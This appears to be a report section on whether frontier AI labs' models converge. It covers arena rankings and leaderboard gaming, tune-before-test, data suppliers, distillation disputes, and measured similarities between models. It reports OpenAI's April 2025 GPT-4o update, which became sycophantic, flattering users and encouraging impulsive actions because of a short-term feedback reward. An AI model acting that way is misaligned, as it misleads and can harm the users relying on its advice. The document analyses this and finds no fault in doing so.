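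Labs also specialise by task. In a survey of AI assistant users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that overall satisfaction with the leading products was similar but that Claude led on technical tasks. Developers made up 31% of Claude's users, so its rating may partly reflect who uses it. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic receives 54% of business spending on AI coding tools. Yet coding isn't among the relative strengths that Raman and colleagues report for the group containing Anthropic. Categories in a preference arena may therefore miss some differences that customers pay for.

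Switching patterns also suggest that customers regard models as different. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined several releases on OpenRouter. New versions of Claude Sonnet mainly replaced older versions of Sonnet, not other labs' models. Two Gemini releases added to total use without obviously taking customers from any lab. If customers saw the labs' models as interchangeable, a better model should have drawn users from all of them. This evidence is from early 2025, when the gaps between top models were larger.

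Personality may be a shallower difference, since the persona-tuned models in Parikh's census stood out mainly because they sampled more widely.

The most direct evidence that labs' models have different strengths in professional work comes from Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Harvey used only OpenAI's models until 2025, when its own tests of legal tasks led it to add Anthropic's and Google's. Google's Gemini was best at drafting, and OpenAI's o3 was best at pre-trial analysis. A law firm that sends each task to the strongest model should get better work but no second opinion, because only one model handles each task.

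## Benchmarks and preference arenas as shared targets

The argument that labs gain by matching their rivals assumes that labs care about winning comparisons. Most public comparisons of models are fixed benchmarks or preference arenas, and both give every lab the same target.

In a fixed benchmark, every model answers the same questions. A program or human grader marks the answers against a key, and the models are ranked by the share they get right. Many benchmarks are public, so labs can work out in advance which kinds of answers earn credit. If the key contains a mistake, a model that makes the same mistake scores higher.

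An arena has no key, only people's votes between two unnamed models' answers to prompts they wrote themselves. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena, which supplied the ratings that Raman and colleagues analysed. By 22 November 2026 its text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026). Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength, R, and assumes that

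P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

A program then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Arena can therefore rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. Donahue and Raghavan used the same formula for a user choosing between two models, so the incentives they derived should also apply to a ranking like Arena's.

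Arena publishes the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, known as Elo, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, explain. On that scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. For a lead of 25 points, 10^(−25/400) is about 0.87, so A wins 1/1.87 of its comparisons with B, or 54%.

### What a high rank is worth

Most of the evidence on how much labs gain from a high rank is indirect. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li et al., 2026) cites reports that consumers, investors and technology companies treat arena rankings as credible signals of quality, but we don't know how many customers or how much investment a higher rank brings.

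Labs act as if rank matters. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an arena rating of 1,417. On 20 November 2024, OpenAI took first place from Google, and Google took it back the next day with a different version of Gemini. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Google is unlikely to have done this without testing several versions at once.

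Labs compete over small differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the ratings of four labs' best models were within 25 points of one another in March 2026, compared with about 97 in the previous year's edition. The table compares those ratings with Arena's from November.

| Lab | Best rating, March 2026 | Best rating, 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 1,507 |
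| xAI | 1,495 | Outside the top 15 (1,493 or lower) |
| Google | 1,494 | 1,527 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | Outside the top 15 (1,493 or lower) |
| Meta | 1,335 | 1,512 |

The leading labs have moved slightly further apart since March. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 a rating of 1,488, so the fourth-best lab's rating must be between 1,488 and 1,493. The top four labs therefore span 34 to 39 points, and the first would beat the fourth about 55% of the time. Some places in the ranking are close to arbitrary, because the models in seventh to tenth place have ratings from 1,503 to 1,501, with margins of error of 3 to 9 points.

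Close ratings are still no sign of similar behaviour, because two very different answers may each appeal to half the voters.

The text arena also seems to miss much of what labs have been improving. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 in both March and November, which suggests that the scale hardly moved, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 is rated 1,502. Yet in Epoch AI's *Models*, which ranks models by their results on many benchmarks, the top ten are all newer than Opus 4.6. An OpenAI model from September 2026 is first on that list, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which joined the text arena the same month, isn't in the arena's top 15.

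Ordinary chat prompts may be too easy to separate the best models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a ranking, introduced in November 2025, that uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts because they separate models more sharply. Gaps are also wider in Arena's web-development ranking, where people ask for working web pages. The best models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba span 73 points there, which corresponds to a 60% win rate for the first against the fourth. Labs that do well in one ranking can do poorly in another, so they can't all be aiming at the text arena with equal effort or success.

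### Training for a fixed benchmark

*Leaderboard Incentives* explains why competition over a benchmark may never reach a stable outcome. It models the benchmark as a two-stage game in which the designer first chooses how to test the models. Each lab, whose model has some underlying capability, then decides how much extra training to do for that test. The lab pays for the extra training and receives a reward that depends only on its rank.

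Suppose first place is worth 10 to a lab and second place is worth 4. If neither lab trains for the test, lab A ranks first because its model is slightly better, but lab B can overtake it by spending 1 on such training, for a gain of 6. A can then spend a little to retake the lead, and the two keep outbidding each other until B would have to spend more than 6, when it does better to stop and accept second place. But once B stops, A is wasting its money, so it cuts back, and B can overtake cheaply again.

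Chen, Zhang and Hardt prove a general version in three steps:

1. In any stable outcome, better models rank above worse ones. If a weaker model were ahead, the stronger lab could overtake it for no more than the weaker lab had spent to get there.
2. The lab in last place therefore gains nothing from extra training and does none. The lab above it then needs none to stay ahead, and so on up the ranking. The only possible stable outcome is that nobody trains for the test.
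3. That outcome is stable only if, for every lab below first place, the cost of overtaking the next model is at least as large as the reward for doing so.

If any lab can overtake the one ranked just above it for less than the reward is worth, no stable outcome exists. This is most likely when scores are close together, as they are on old benchmarks where every top model scores near the maximum and on new ones where every model scores near the minimum. The proof assumes that each lab chooses a fixed amount of training, so it doesn't rule out a stable pattern in which labs vary the amount at random.

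The proposed remedy is *tune-before-test*. The designer gives every model the same training on the benchmark's task before scoring it. Training for a test has diminishing returns, so a lab that has done some in secret gains little once every model has been through the same course. The paper describes the returns with

log(s / (1 − s)) = α + β · log(1 + e)

where s is the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, e is the number of training steps, α is how well the model does without them, and β is how quickly it learns.

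Chen, Zhang and Hardt tried this on five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, using a test of what pronouns refer to. Without common tuning, one of the models needed only 18 extra steps to overtake the next. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, overtaking the next model would take at least 384,668 more. That number is extrapolated from curves fitted to at most 3,000 steps, so it indicates only that overtaking would take many more steps.

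Much less tuning may be enough. In one example, where a higher place is worth 1,000 steps of training to a lab, the paper estimates that about 4 steps of common tuning would discourage the lab from trying to overtake a stronger model. But the stronger model in that example learns about three times as fast as the weaker one, so tuning quickly widens its lead. If both learned equally fast, the formula would require about 72 steps. Models from different frontier labs might well learn at more similar speeds than five sizes of one model do.

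Tune-before-test has drawbacks too. Someone has to pay for the training, and labs would have to let the designer train their closed models. The final score also partly measures how well a model learns the task, which may not be what the buyer wants to know.

Tune-before-test would remove one reason for labs to train their models on the same narrow tasks. They would still have reason to pursue the same broad capabilities, since better models would rank higher. The game gives each model a single score, so it can't show whether models trained for the same test make the same mistakes.

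### Choosing the version that voters like

A lab that wants a higher arena rating can train several versions of a model, enter them under false names and keep the one that voters prefer. It can also train on the votes, or on similar prompts and preferences. Singh and colleagues studied both methods using records of about 2 million arena comparisons from 2023 to 2025. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, a lab that competes in the arena. The dispute began partly because Cohere thought one of its models was appearing too rarely.

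They found 27 private versions of Meta's models on the arena in the month before Llama 4's release, and 10 of Google's between January and March 2025. Labs could withdraw these versions without anyone seeing the scores. The best of many scores is usually higher than a typical one, partly because some versions are better and partly because some are lucky. If the ratings of N versions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gain from picking the best is

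gain = σ · m(N)

where m is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but report it as about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula gives the spread that each figure implies.

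| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Standard deviation it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 5 |

A standard deviation of 5 is about what luck alone would produce. IT之家 lists a model with about 4,300 votes and a margin of error of 10 points, and such margins are usually about two standard deviations. So LMArena's estimate is roughly what a lab would gain by entering 50 identical copies. LMArena is right that this gain fades as new votes come in.

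The gain from real differences between versions of a model does not fade. LMArena doesn't deny this but considers it a benefit, because the arena has helped the lab find its best model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena says it is "a positive thing" if testing helps labs suit the preferences of millions of people. The two sides therefore disagree less about the statistics than about whether a model that suits voters better is a better model.

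Singh and colleagues also entered some of Cohere's models as an experiment. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both cases, so the second pair is only weak evidence that ratings of different versions vary by more than chance.

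A lab can gain by entering copies of its model in an arena, even without private tests. Hays and colleagues prove this for a lab with a real but uncertain chance of first place, assuming that every model is public and that votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Suppose two labs have equally good models. If each enters one, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If one lab enters a second copy, its chance rises to about 67%, because it has two of the three entries. Luck matters more when models are closely matched, and when Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-placed model beat the 20th only 58% of the time.

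Under their solution, *You-Rank-We-Rank*, each lab ranks its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a lab submits two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. Copy 1 keeps its score if it gets more support than copy 2, and otherwise both copies receive copy 1's score. Either way, the lab's best score is copy 1's, so the second copy doesn't help. In general, adding copies gives a lab almost no advantage, and any that remains shrinks at least as fast as the inverse square root of the number of votes per pair of models.

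Entering copies changes the ranking without changing any model, as do other tricks that Fleisig and colleagues tested on arena data, such as dishonest voting and choosing prompts that favour one model. Together, these other tricks could lift a model by up to 45 places. None of this makes rival labs' models more alike, but choosing and releasing the version that voters really prefer could.

### Training on the votes

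To estimate how much a lab could gain by training on arena data, Singh and colleagues trained the same small base model three times, changing only the share of arena conversations in the training examples. They compared each resulting model with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from the arena. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on arena prompts | MMLU score |
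|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena points out that a language model judged these comparisons, not human voters, so the numbers don't measure changes in arena rating. The exam tests only knowledge and reasoning, and a model can become much more pleasant or useful to talk to without scoring higher on it. Still, the result is good evidence that a lab can train a model to do better in this kind of comparison without making it more capable in general.

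The labs also receive much of the same material. Each comparison sends one prompt to two models, often from rival labs. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models took part in 20.4% of the arena's traffic and Google's in 19.2%. Some prompts also recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Arena shares conversations with labs that test unreleased models "to help them improve their models," according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If several labs train on this material, they are learning from overlapping groups of people and prompts. Labs don't usually disclose whether they train on it, though Singh and colleagues think it likely.

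Arena has changed some of its rules since the dispute. In September 2025 it began marking the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its public release. If a lab previews a model under its real name, it must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs. An earlier version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let labs choose the standing instructions for a public model on the site, but the current version doesn't mention this.

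The two strictest proposals from Singh and colleagues were to publish every private score permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena adopted neither. Labs can still test as many private versions as Arena has room for and see the results in private.

The new rules make it harder to gain a high rank dishonestly, but they may also increase the pressure on labs to release models that behave the way voters like. Previously, a lab could enter a version that voters liked and release a different one to its customers, which it can't do if it has to release the model it entered.

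### Llama 4 and GPT-4o

Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 shows the difference between raising a model's rank and changing the product. In the launch announcement, Meta attributed the model's arena rating of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version". This version ranked second in the arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but it was not the version that people could download. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that many people noticed that the two versions behaved drastically differently.

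LMArena described Meta's entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticised Meta for not making this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder suggests that Meta may have tuned it to give detailed, well-structured answers. Critics also suspected Meta of training on benchmark questions, and Stanford HAI notes that the company disputed the accusations.

The released Maverick is now 260th in the text arena. Older models usually rank lower, but Meta's even older Llama 3.1 405B is 252nd and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 95th. The comparison is rough, because Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro after April 2025 and Arena has changed its methods. Even so, tuning Maverick for voters seems to have gained it many places. Meta didn't release the tuned version, so the episode mostly affected the ranking. It suggests how strongly voters reward certain behaviour, but not how much that behaviour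 has reached customers.

At OpenAI the change did reach customers on 25 April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

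OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, not on an arena. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company says this change weakened the influence of its main reward. In an invented example of how this could happen, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins on the main reward alone, but the flattering one wins if the two scores are added with equal weight.

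| Weight on user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Training now favours the flattering answer, though neither answer has changed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery to an excessive focus on short-term feedback, and the company said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

User preferences also influenced the decision to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. But it had done well in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, and OpenAI went ahead because of these results. This is the clearest documented case here of a preference measure changing what a lab released.

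OpenAI was responding to its own users when it released the flattering model, and a lab with no rivals could have made the same mistake, so the episode is not evidence that labs copy one another. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the model also shows that people may reward flattery in single answers and still dislike a flattering model. Arena votes resemble thumbs-up ratings in this respect, because voters usually judge a short exchange and never find out whether the advice was good. Customers who can leave for another lab may therefore discourage flattery even if arena voters reward it.

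### Whether raters' tastes have spread

If raters everywhere like long, neatly formatted or flattering answers, labs that train on ratings could all end up producing them. Arena evidently thinks that style affects votes, because it corrects for it. A correction of this kind adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log(P / (1 − P)) = R_A − R_B + c · x

Here x is a measurable difference between the two answers, such as how much longer A's is, and c is how strongly voters respond to it. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 55% of the time for that reason alone. Without the correction, its rating would be 35 points higher, more than the gap between four labs in March 2026. The correction attributes this advantage to c, so the two ratings are equal. In May 2026 Arena used the same method to correct for two other biases in votes from its direct chats. Voters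 favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

The Stanford HAI ratings include the style correction, so length and formatting probably explain less of the leaders' closeness than they otherwise would. But the correction can adjust only for features that Arena measures, and a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. Voters' tastes also vary by task. In August 2025 Arena went back to the uncorrected formula for its search ranking after noticing that style affected votes differently there. A lab that trains on the raw votes will still learn whatever voters like, however Arena calculates the ratings.

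There is little direct evidence that these tastes have spread from lab to lab. The Llama 4 and GPT-4o cases each involve one company tuning one model. Singh and colleagues trained a single small base model and measured how often the resulting model won, not whether it had become more like its rivals. Qiu and colleagues found growing differences in style between families of open models, which is evidence against convergence in style.

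A proper test of the idea would need a series of releases from several labs, all answering the same prompts. Researchers could measure length, formatting and agreement with the user, use votes to estimate how much raters reward each one, and check whether the labs' models had moved together toward what raters reward. Models whose makers ignore the arena would be a useful comparison, because formatting habits could also spread through shared training text. Arena publishes some of its conversations and votes, so outsiders could start this work.

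It also matters which tastes spread. Readers would be mildly annoyed if every lab's model used too many bullet points, but if every model tended to agree with its users, someone with a bad business plan could ask three of them for advice and hear three times that it was a good one.

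## Shared data suppliers, copied outputs and moving staff

Many labs buy ratings and examples from the same few firms, so they could train their models on the same people's tastes even if they ignored every public ranking. They also train on one another's outputs and hire one another's researchers. Copied outputs probably explain some measured similarities between models. The claim that shared suppliers and moving staff also make models alike still rests on inference.

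### What data suppliers sell

A data supplier recruits people with the skills a lab needs, gives them the lab's instructions and delivers their work in a form the lab can train on. The simplest product is a rating, where a worker reads two answers and picks the better one. The lab trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains its main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Suppliers also sell demonstrations, in which an expert writes a good answer for the model to imitate.

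For longer tasks, suppliers offer practice environments and grading rules, called rubrics. A practice environment might be a copy of a company's accounting software, with a list of tasks and a program that checks whether the model has completed each one. A rubric assigns points to the parts of a good answer. Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for memos about unfair dismissal, with 4 points for the right statute, 3 for the filing deadline and 3 for a clear recommendation. A memo that also warns the client about weak evidence earns nothing extra, so training on this rubric doesn't teach a model to give the warning. If the same lawyer writes a similar rubric for a second lab, both labs' models may leave the warning out.

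Several suppliers work for more than one leading lab. Mercor, which hires professionals as contractors to improve models' answers, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of it came from companies that build general-purpose models, according to *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein). Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (Zeff, 2025) adds Meta. Turing sells access to part-time programmers. *The Startup Fueling OpenAI and Anthropic’s Coding Race* (Efrati) describes a meeting at which Google managers asked whether Turing could help improve Google's AI at coding. Surge AI has described its work for Anthropic and OpenAI, including a well-known set of school maths problems. Scale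 AI's clients before mid-2025 included Meta and, according to Verdict, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

| Lab | Scale AI (before June 2025) | Surge AI | Mercor | Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Anthropic | | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Google | Customer | | Customer | Asked for help |
| Meta | Customer | | Customer | |
| Microsoft | Customer | | | |
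| xAI | Customer | | | |

A blank cell means only that these accounts don't mention the pair, so the real overlap is probably larger.

Labs that share a supplier may get similar data even if their contracts forbid the supplier to resell it. Each lab commissions its own work and is unlikely to pay for expert answers that its rivals could also buy, but the workers can usually take on another lab's project. A doctor who has learnt to mark down any medical answer without a warning may well keep doing so on the next project. The supplier's managers can also reuse their guidelines, training courses and quality checks without passing on any ratings.

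A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a worker's rating of an answer is the sum of two unrelated parts: how well the answer follows the lab's guidelines, g, and how well it suits the worker's own habits of judging, h. If two labs use the same workers but have unrelated guidelines that matter equally, the correlation between their ratings of the same answers is

var(h) / (var(g) + var(h))

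If habits account for 30% of the variation, the correlation is 0.3, although no data has passed between the labs.

Buying from more suppliers could make the labs' models more alike. If five labs each use a different supplier, each model reflects a different group's habits, but if all five spread their spending across the same five suppliers, every model reflects the same average of those habits.

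Some of these habits may also come from the workers' professions. Zeff reports that Mercor connects labs with former employees of investment banks, consultancies and law firms. Two suppliers that hire former bankers will probably sell similar judgements about what a good financial report looks like. Labs could therefore become alike in this respect without sharing a supplier.

Labs rarely disclose which supplier produced which data, so outsiders can't easily compare models that share a supplier with models that don't. Nobody has shown how much of the similarity between models, if any, comes from shared suppliers.

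### Meta's investment in Scale AI

A lab's data orders can reveal its plans. If a lab suddenly asks for thousands of worked tax returns, its supplier can guess what the next model is for. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in the data supplier Scale AI, as Nguyen (2025) reported in *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run a new AI unit at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board.

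Scale's other customers reacted within days. Google had paid Scale $150 million in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had set aside $200 million for 2025. Verdict reports that Google began talks with Scale's competitors about moving the work, and that Microsoft and xAI were also considering leaving. Metz (2025) reports in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI also began to phase out its work with Scale, and that the deal had raised concerns that Meta might learn about its rivals' AI development.

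OpenAI's departure from Scale is weaker evidence of such concerns than Google's. Johnivan (2025) reported in *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, and that OpenAI insisted it had decided to leave long before Meta's deal.

The case suggests that labs guard their training data closely and will drop a supplier that might leak it, which limits how much they can share through suppliers. But labs that leave one shared supplier often go to another, which brings the same risk of leaks. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million that September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that some of the growth may have come from customers who left Scale. In March 2026 a cyberattack on Mercor reportedly exposed up to four terabytes of internal data, and Meta paused its work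 with the company.

The Scale case also allows a rough test of whether sharing a data supplier makes labs' models more alike. If it does, Google's and Meta's models should have become less similar after mid-2025, compared with pairs of labs that had never shared Scale. The result would be hard to interpret, because Meta rebuilt its AI team at the same time.

### How distillation works

A lab that wants its model to behave more like a rival's can copy the rival's answers directly. In distillation, a lab trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The usual steps are:

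1. Collect prompts that cover the skills the student should learn.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, with its reasoning if possible.
3. Discard answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, gives an example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be reused.

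A lab that distils its own model can copy more than the text. It can see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, and train the student to match these probabilities by minimising

Σ p_T · log(p_T / p_S)

where p_T is the teacher's probability for a token and p_S is the student's. Suppose the teacher continues "time is a" with "river" 60% of the time and "thief" 30% of the time. A single written answer might reveal only the river, but the probabilities reveal both preferences and their sizes. A rival that can buy only text has to ask many times to learn as much. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, which may be one reason why models from the same company share more errors.

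Whether the student also copies the teacher's mistakes depends largely on the third step. If the teacher gets 10 of 100 maths problems wrong, a lab with an answer key can remove all 10. But when 10 of 100 replies about a business plan contain bad advice, the lab may have nothing to check them against, so the student learns the bad advice along with the good. We therefore expect distillation to spread errors mainly on questions where users can't easily check the answers either.

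### The dispute over Chinese labs

Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House made similar accusations in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the copied abilities might not last as US companies got better at detecting distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

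Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They called distillation in general "a legitimate and useful technique" but described these campaigns as the core of the companies' strategy. They also said the companies had hidden their requests behind intermediaries and shared subscriptions.

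Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek copied from 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, before some of the 12 existed, and one of the 12, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025, which may explain part of the mismatch. The agencies also say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 became public in June 2026 and K3 came out in July, so the copying probably happened late in K3's training.

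Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting with US officials in Chengdu in July. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. The same official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling distillation only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

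The second view seems more plausible for capability. Pretraining a modern model takes trillions of tokens, so billions of copied tokens can't replace it, though they could make up much of post-training. But a small amount of copying can have a large effect on behaviour. Fortier and colleagues taught a model an unusual metaphor using less than 1% of its training examples. So a student model could get most of its ability from its own developer's training and many of its habits from a rival's model.

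American labs copy from one another too. TechRound reports that Elon Musk, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, said xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models, and that AI companies generally distil other AI companies' models.

A model trained on the outputs of several others may not closely resemble any of them. The agencies say DeepSeek trained on outputs from models made by four US companies. Mixing sources can change what a model learns. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found in an experiment that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, reduced models' tendency to favour their own answers. The reduction was largest with human-written data and smallest with data from a single source model.

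### Measured similarities between students and teachers

The most recent evidence comes from writing style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They showed each text to other models and asked which lab's model had written it, without giving a list of candidates. The three best detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

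All three detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. This pattern mostly matches the accusations and Musk's testimony. In Moonshot's case, it appeared suddenly. Fable 5.2 had correctly recognised 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3.

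A detector that has never seen a new model's writing may simply guess a famous lab. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases in which detectors attributed an open model's text to Claude. They make an exception for K3 and GLM-5.3 because the detectors pointed to the same traits in these models' texts as in Claude's, including dry wit, spaces around dashes and endings that return to the opening. All three were much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts.

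Models' tool-use habits show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or exchanging a purchase. They looked separately at optional tools, which some successful models used and others skipped, because every successful model has to use certain tools and agreement on those shows little. The table compares several models with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The overall score also covers the order in which a model uses tools and how it reuses their results. "Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts.

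| Model | Agreement on optional tools | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, thinking | 82.6% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 76.1% |
| Kimi K2, without thinking | 70.2% | 77.9% |

With thinking on, Kimi K2 matched Claude's optional choices slightly more often than another Claude model did, but with thinking off, it matched them less often than GPT-5 did. If K2 inherited these habits from Claude, they appear only in some conditions.

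A small experiment shows that distillation can cause this kind of similarity. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on records of Claude completing 200 tasks. Its overall similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which played no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. If the training had only made Qwen better at the tasks, it would probably have become more similar to both models.

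Systemic risk depends most on whether student and teacher models fail in the same way, and there is little evidence on this. On tasks where both models succeeded, Kimi K2 agreed with Claude on 66% of optional tools and with GPT-5 on 14%. On tasks where both failed, it agreed with Claude on 36% and with GPT-5 on 39%. By this measure, Kimi K2's closer resemblance to Claude disappeared when both models failed. Choosing the same tools isn't the same as making the same mistakes, so this result isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that sounds like Claude also fails like Claude.

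Similarity is also a poor guide to who copied whom. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, compared with 3.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.63 for Llama 3.1. They treat the higher scores as signs of distillation, but models could also score highly because their makers chose similar training data or aimed for a similar style. In tests where the teacher model was known, *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that raw similarity scores identified it hardly better than guessing (0.52, where 0.5 is chance). The sudden change between Kimi K2.6 and K3 is more convincing evidence of copying than a high score alone.

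The results also suggest that distillation makes followers resemble leaders more than it makes leaders resemble one another. Detectors can still tell Claude, GPT and Gemini apart almost perfectly. A business that uses both Claude and GPT has little reason to worry about distillation between them, but one that keeps Kimi K3 as a backup for Claude may be getting less variety than it expects.

### Copying without meaning to

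Labs can also copy rivals by accident, because the public web that they all collect contains more and more text written by models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that recent models complete "time is a" with "river" 80% of the time. Suppose human writers do so 30% of the time. If models write a tenth of the text, the overall share of "river" rises to 35% (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 80), and if they write half, it rises to 55%. Every model trained on this text learns the stronger preference, even if another lab's models wrote it.

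*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which models lost variety after training on model-written text, and others in which people's writing became more uniform when they used AI. It suggests the two effects could reinforce each other. How far this has gone in frontier models is unknown because labs don't publish how much of their training text came from models.

Labs could filter out much of this AI-written text. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written ones. But GPT-6.1 Sol, another good detector, costs $27 per 1,000 documents, so checking a billion would cost $27 million. A lab would need a cheaper filter for most of its text.

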